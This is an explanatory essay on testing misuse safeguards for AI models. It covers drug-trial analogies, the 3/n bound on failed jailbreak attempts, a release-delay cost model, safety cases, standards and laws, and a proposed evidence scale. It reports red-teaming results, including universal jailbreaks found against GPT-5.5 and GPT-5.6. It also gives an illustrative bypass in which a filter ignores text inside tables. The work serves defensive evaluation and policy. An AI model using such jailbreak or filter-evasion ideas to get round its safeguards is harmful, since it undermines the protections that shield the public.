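A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials before approval. Researchers first test for side effects and a safe dose in a small group, often a few dozen people. In the second phase they test for signs that the drug works, and in the third they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. They expose more people only when the earlier results justify it.

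A developer can also widen access to a model in stages. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6's most sensitive cybersecurity and biology abilities to vetted users. A failure during this stage does less damage, but vetted users are less likely than the public to attack the safeguards, so their good behavior is weak evidence of security.

Researchers also register a drug trial in advance, stating its main outcome and how many patients they will enroll. This makes it harder to change either after seeing the results. Before testing a defense, a developer could register the attackers' goal, their budget and the rule for stopping. The stopping rule matters a great deal because the chatbot defenses that Deep and colleagues broke had all survived the early rounds.

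Regulators sometimes approve a drug because it improves a surrogate outcome, such as tumor size, on the condition that the company later tests whether patients live longer. The later test matters because a drug can improve a surrogate and still do harm. In CAST, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths. A similar condition would make sense for defenses tested only on a fixed list of attacks. The developer could deploy a low-risk defense on that evidence but would have to complete an adaptive test by a set date.

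Evidence is still needed after approval. The reversals collected by Herrera-Perez and colleagues include an implant that treats inflammation by releasing a steroid inside the eye. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 2005. In a trial published in 2017, average visual acuity after seven years had fallen by about six points in patients with the implant and risen by about one point in patients who took drugs that act on the whole body. The agency had also cleared the chest-compression machine that did worse than manual compressions by paramedics. That clearance came in 2002, four years before the trial that reversed it.

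The comparison is weaker for the harm caused by delay. Delaying a good drug leaves patients ill, and delaying an extra filter for a product already in use leaves its users exposed. But when a company delays a new model, nobody can attack that model in the meantime, and the harm is the loss of whatever good it would have done, which can be substantial. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that defenders' chance to benefit from this may shrink as models get better at attacking.

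### What a run of failed attacks shows

FAR.AI's minimum price of $14,200 for a jailbreak rests on the 3/n rule, which is easy to derive. Suppose testers make n independent attempts to break a defense, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

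(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

Even when the bound is low, an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can still be likely to succeed by making enough of them. After 1,000 failures, the bound is 0.3%. If that is the true success rate, another 1,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Similarly, if 1,000 random combinations from FAR.AI's toolkit fail, up to about 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations could still work.

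More importantly, the formula covers only further attempts of the same kind. Suppose a tester makes 300 unsuccessful attempts, which puts an upper bound of 1% on her success rate. While reading the replies to those attempts, she notices that the filter ignores text inside tables. If attacks that use tables succeed 5% of the time, she has a 95% chance of breaking the defense within 60 of them, even though the 300 failures were accurate evidence about her old method.

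GPT-5.6 is close to a real example. FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed combinations produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI, which could change its method, had found several only weeks earlier. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI had blocked those jailbreaks before FAR.AI ran its test. Unlike a real attacker, AISI could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and could see at once how the classifiers had labeled each message. Even so, zero successes out of 1,500 doesn't put a 0.2% limit on a skilled attacker's success rate.

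Even when a defense has stopped every attack in testing, the reported results should describe the attackers, as in "six experts with full knowledge of the design found nothing in 400 hours." No simple formula converts this result into a probability, but it is much better evidence than a large number of attempts from one program.

### When waiting is worth the cost

Suppose a company could release a model today or spend m more months on testing and repairs. Waiting is better if

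(p₀ − p₁) × H > B × m

where p₀ is the chance of a harmful break if the company releases now, p₁ is the chance after testing and repairs, H is the expected harm from such a break, and B is the benefit of having the model available for one month. The left side is the harm that waiting prevents, and the right side is the benefit it gives up.

The figures in the table below are invented. In each case, testing takes one month, and a month of use is worth $20 million to the public.

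| Case | Chance of a harmful break | Harm from a break | Expected harm prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate harm | Falls from 10% to 5% | $200 million | $10 million | Release |
| Severe harm | Falls from 10% to 5% | $1 billion | $50 million | Wait |
| Severe harm, weak test | Falls from 10% to 9% | $1 billion | $10 million | Release, or find a better test |
| Severe harm, mostly possible with other models | Falls from 10% to 5% | $100 million added | $5 million | Release |
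| Severe harm that builds up slowly, fixed within a week | Falls from 10% to 5% | $25 million | $1.25 million | Release |

With a good test, waiting a month becomes worthwhile when the harm reaches $400 million, because 5% of that is $20 million, the cost of a month's delay. At $1 billion, waiting is worth up to two and a half months. In the last row, the harm would build up at $100 million a month for ten months if nobody stopped it, so a company that finds and fixes the problem in a week prevents nearly all of it. This is the strongest argument for quick repair, but it fails if the whole $1 billion of damage could happen in one afternoon.

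Very large harms can change the answer even when they are unlikely. Suppose the company in the first row thinks a break has a 99% chance of causing $200 million of harm and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion. The expected harm from a break rises to about $1.2 billion. Testing would then prevent about $60 million of expected harm, so the company should wait.

Real companies don't know these numbers. The failure rates in earlier tests suggest that a skilled attacker will usually find some way through, but harm also requires someone with bad intentions to find one and use it successfully. A company also gets much of the benefit of an early release as revenue, while other people may suffer most of the harm. The company will therefore tend to favor release more than the public would, which is a reason to have outsiders check its calculation.

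### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

A UK Ministry of Defence standard, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence," that a system is safe for a particular use. Engineers in other industries have long written safety cases. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute. The example is meant to turn the results of attacks on safeguards into an estimate of risk.

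The example concerns novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts first write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Paid attackers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each attacker gets over time. Every answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards).

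The developer uses these records to estimate

yearly risk = a × D × average chance that an attempt succeeds

where a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a success. The average takes account of how long different people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded model and without any model, and the difference is the risk that the release adds.

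Suppose there are ten attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion in damage. If 0.1% of attempts would succeed without the model and 0.15% would succeed with the safeguarded model, the release raises expected damage from $10 million to $15 million a year. The developer compares the $5 million increase with a limit it set in advance.

In this model, safeguards reduce risk by using up the attacker's time. Suppose someone needs 50 answers and could use five a day. With an unprotected model, the work would take ten days. If getting past the safeguards adds 20 days, it would take 30, and some people will give up before then.

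A single universal jailbreak is very damaging. If it takes seven hours to find and then works on every request, it adds less than a day to a project lasting weeks. A novice could also copy or buy one. Clymer and colleagues therefore assume that the developer keeps attacking its own system after release, buys jailbreaks on the black market when a novice could afford them, and retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. If the estimated risk is about to pass the limit, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

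Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, but they also simulated what would happen if all the safeguards suddenly failed. With their example numbers, the risk passed the limit three months later, so one month was short enough. The delay was that long only because an attempt to cause harm takes a long time. They acknowledge that their method doesn't suit harms that need only a few answers or a few days, and they call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

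A safety case can be useful even when its final number is unreliable, because the developer has to state each assumption and outsiders can dispute those assumptions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, some developers have begun to explore safety cases.

### What existing standards require

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its leaderboard in July 2026. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get useful help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Version 1.0 leaves adaptive attacks to later versions. FAR.AI stresses that a model can pass and still be insecure, while a model that fails lacks protections its competitors already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments require the standard for the products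 they buy. That seems reasonable as a first check, because the test is cheap and two well-known models failed it.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarizes the institute's voluntary five-step guidance. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and explains why all of this is enough. Under the guidance, outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. But the guidance accepts several kinds of evidence, including tests on existing datasets, so a developer could follow it without an outsider running an adaptive attack.

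GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, is a review of current practice rather than a standard. It describes the evidence and limitations for training data filtering, safety training, monitoring, access controls, and evaluations before release. It treats evaluations as something that should shape the conditions of a release and continue to guide improvements afterward.

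Developers also set their own thresholds. All members of the Frontier Model Forum have committed to safeguards against large-scale misuse, according to its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and says its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the resulting risks. In addition to AISI's tests, four private firms attacked those safeguards for more than a month. This was a serious effort, and OpenAI disclosed the unfavorable results, but it also decided for itself what was sufficient and released the model despite AISI's results.

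Governments test some models before release, mostly by agreement with the companies. The AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised US government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards for testing before a broad release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It made these promises under an approach the government had set out in a June 2 executive order. Anthropic also called for binding rules for all developers.

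Early access doesn't guarantee that anyone tests the final product. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and that the jailbreak worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how effective the final version was.

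State laws in the United States mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

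Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can be valuable without the auditor trying to break a model's defenses. The auditor might confirm that a company ran all the tests it had promised, even if those tests used only old jailbreaks.

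| Standard or rule | Binding? | Requires adaptive attacks? | Requires outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | No | No | Anyone can run the test |
| AISI's guidance | No | No, but accepts them as evidence | Yes, to gather or assess evidence |
| Clymer and colleagues' safety case | No | Yes | No, employees may do the attacking |
| GovAI's review | No | Sets no requirements | Sets no requirements |
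| OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 | Company policy | Used them | Used them |
| Government testing before release | Mostly voluntary | Depends on the agreement | Yes |
| California and New York laws | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois law | Yes | Not as Morrison Foerster describes it | Yes, for audits from 2028 |

None of these standards and laws clearly requires an adaptive attack by outsiders on the version the public will use. The strongest tests so far have happened because companies agreed to them.

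### A scale that matches claims to evidence

The scale below is this reference's own proposal. The evidence it requires depends on the claim a developer wants to make, because the same test may be enough for a modest claim but far too little for an ambitious one. Each row also requires the evidence in the rows above it.

| Claim | Evidence before acting on it | Duty afterward |
|---|---|---|
| "This method is worth studying" | A stated threat model, results with and without the defense, an adaptive attack by its creators, and code others can run | Correct the claim if someone breaks it |
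| "This layer makes our product safer" | A comparison of the whole product with and without the layer, including false alarms and at least one adaptive attack | Measure the effect in real use, and remove the layer if it adds little |
| "A skilled attacker needs at least this many hours" | Outsiders who know the design attack the release version, with a goal and budget registered in advance | Publish the result, keep testing, and fix serious breaks by a stated deadline |
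| "These safeguards make a very dangerous model safe to release" | Two independent teams attack it, and a safety case shows that the company can detect and stop misuse before it causes disaster | Be ready to withdraw the model, and practice doing so |

The third claim suits a product whose failure would be serious but recoverable, such as an agent with access to company email. The required number of hours should depend on the possible harm. The fourth claim is for models that could help cause mass deaths or shut down a power grid. If such harm could follow within hours of a jailbreak, the safety case can't rely on detecting and fixing the problem. The developer would have to limit access to trusted users or keep the dangerous ability out of the model.

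A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban accounts or repair the model. The evidence for the last two claims therefore has to come from tests in which attackers can retrain the model, and most unlearning methods would fail those tests.

Emergencies should also be an exception. If criminals are already using a jailbreak, the company should add a filter at once and test it later, since the alternative is no protection. It shouldn't advertise the filter as a solution until the test is finished.

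### Cost, secrecy and speed

Good testing is expensive. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, OpenAI's 700,000 hours of GPU time would cost $1.4 million, before paying outside testers. A university group can't spend that much, but it wouldn't have to, because the scale requires only the first level of evidence for publishing a method. For a company releasing one of the world's most capable models, the sum is small compared with the harm a failure could cause. The shortage of skilled attackers is harder to solve. If every developer needed two independent teams for every release, there might not be enough good ones and the requirement could become a formality, so it should apply to very few models at first.

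Stricter testing also has an indirect drawback, because developers often respond to a break by blocking more. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. The company acknowledges that this gets in the way of legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model. Under the scale, developers must report false alarms along with attack success.

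The objection about secrecy has some force, since testers need details that would also help attackers or competitors. But OpenAI gave AISI and the four private firms detailed access to its safeguards without publishing the details. AISI's guidance likewise allows companies to withhold sensitive information from some of the parties involved and to publish a redacted justification. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the defense think tank RUSI, calls for shared rules on giving outsiders secure access to models. The public needs to know which version the testers attacked, how long they had, how much they knew about the design and whether they succeeded, but it doesn't need to see the attack itself.

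Secrecy means readers have to trust the testers, who may depend on the company for future work. Clymer and colleagues recommend that attackers earn large rewards for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the company. Letting a public body choose the testers would also help.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers release new models every few months and may change their safeguards daily, so a full test of every version is impossible. Testers can instead work continuously and repeat the full test only after a major change, such as a new model or a redesigned classifier. For smaller changes, they can rerun earlier successful attacks and spend a few days looking for new ones. A company can also give the model to vetted users while testing continues, so that some people can use it sooner and an early failure does less harm.

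Some delay will remain, and some of it will prove unnecessary. A month of testing also achieves little if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards during that month, as in the fourth row of the invented example. For the most dangerous models, the requirement would therefore work much better as a rule for all developers than as one developer's promise.
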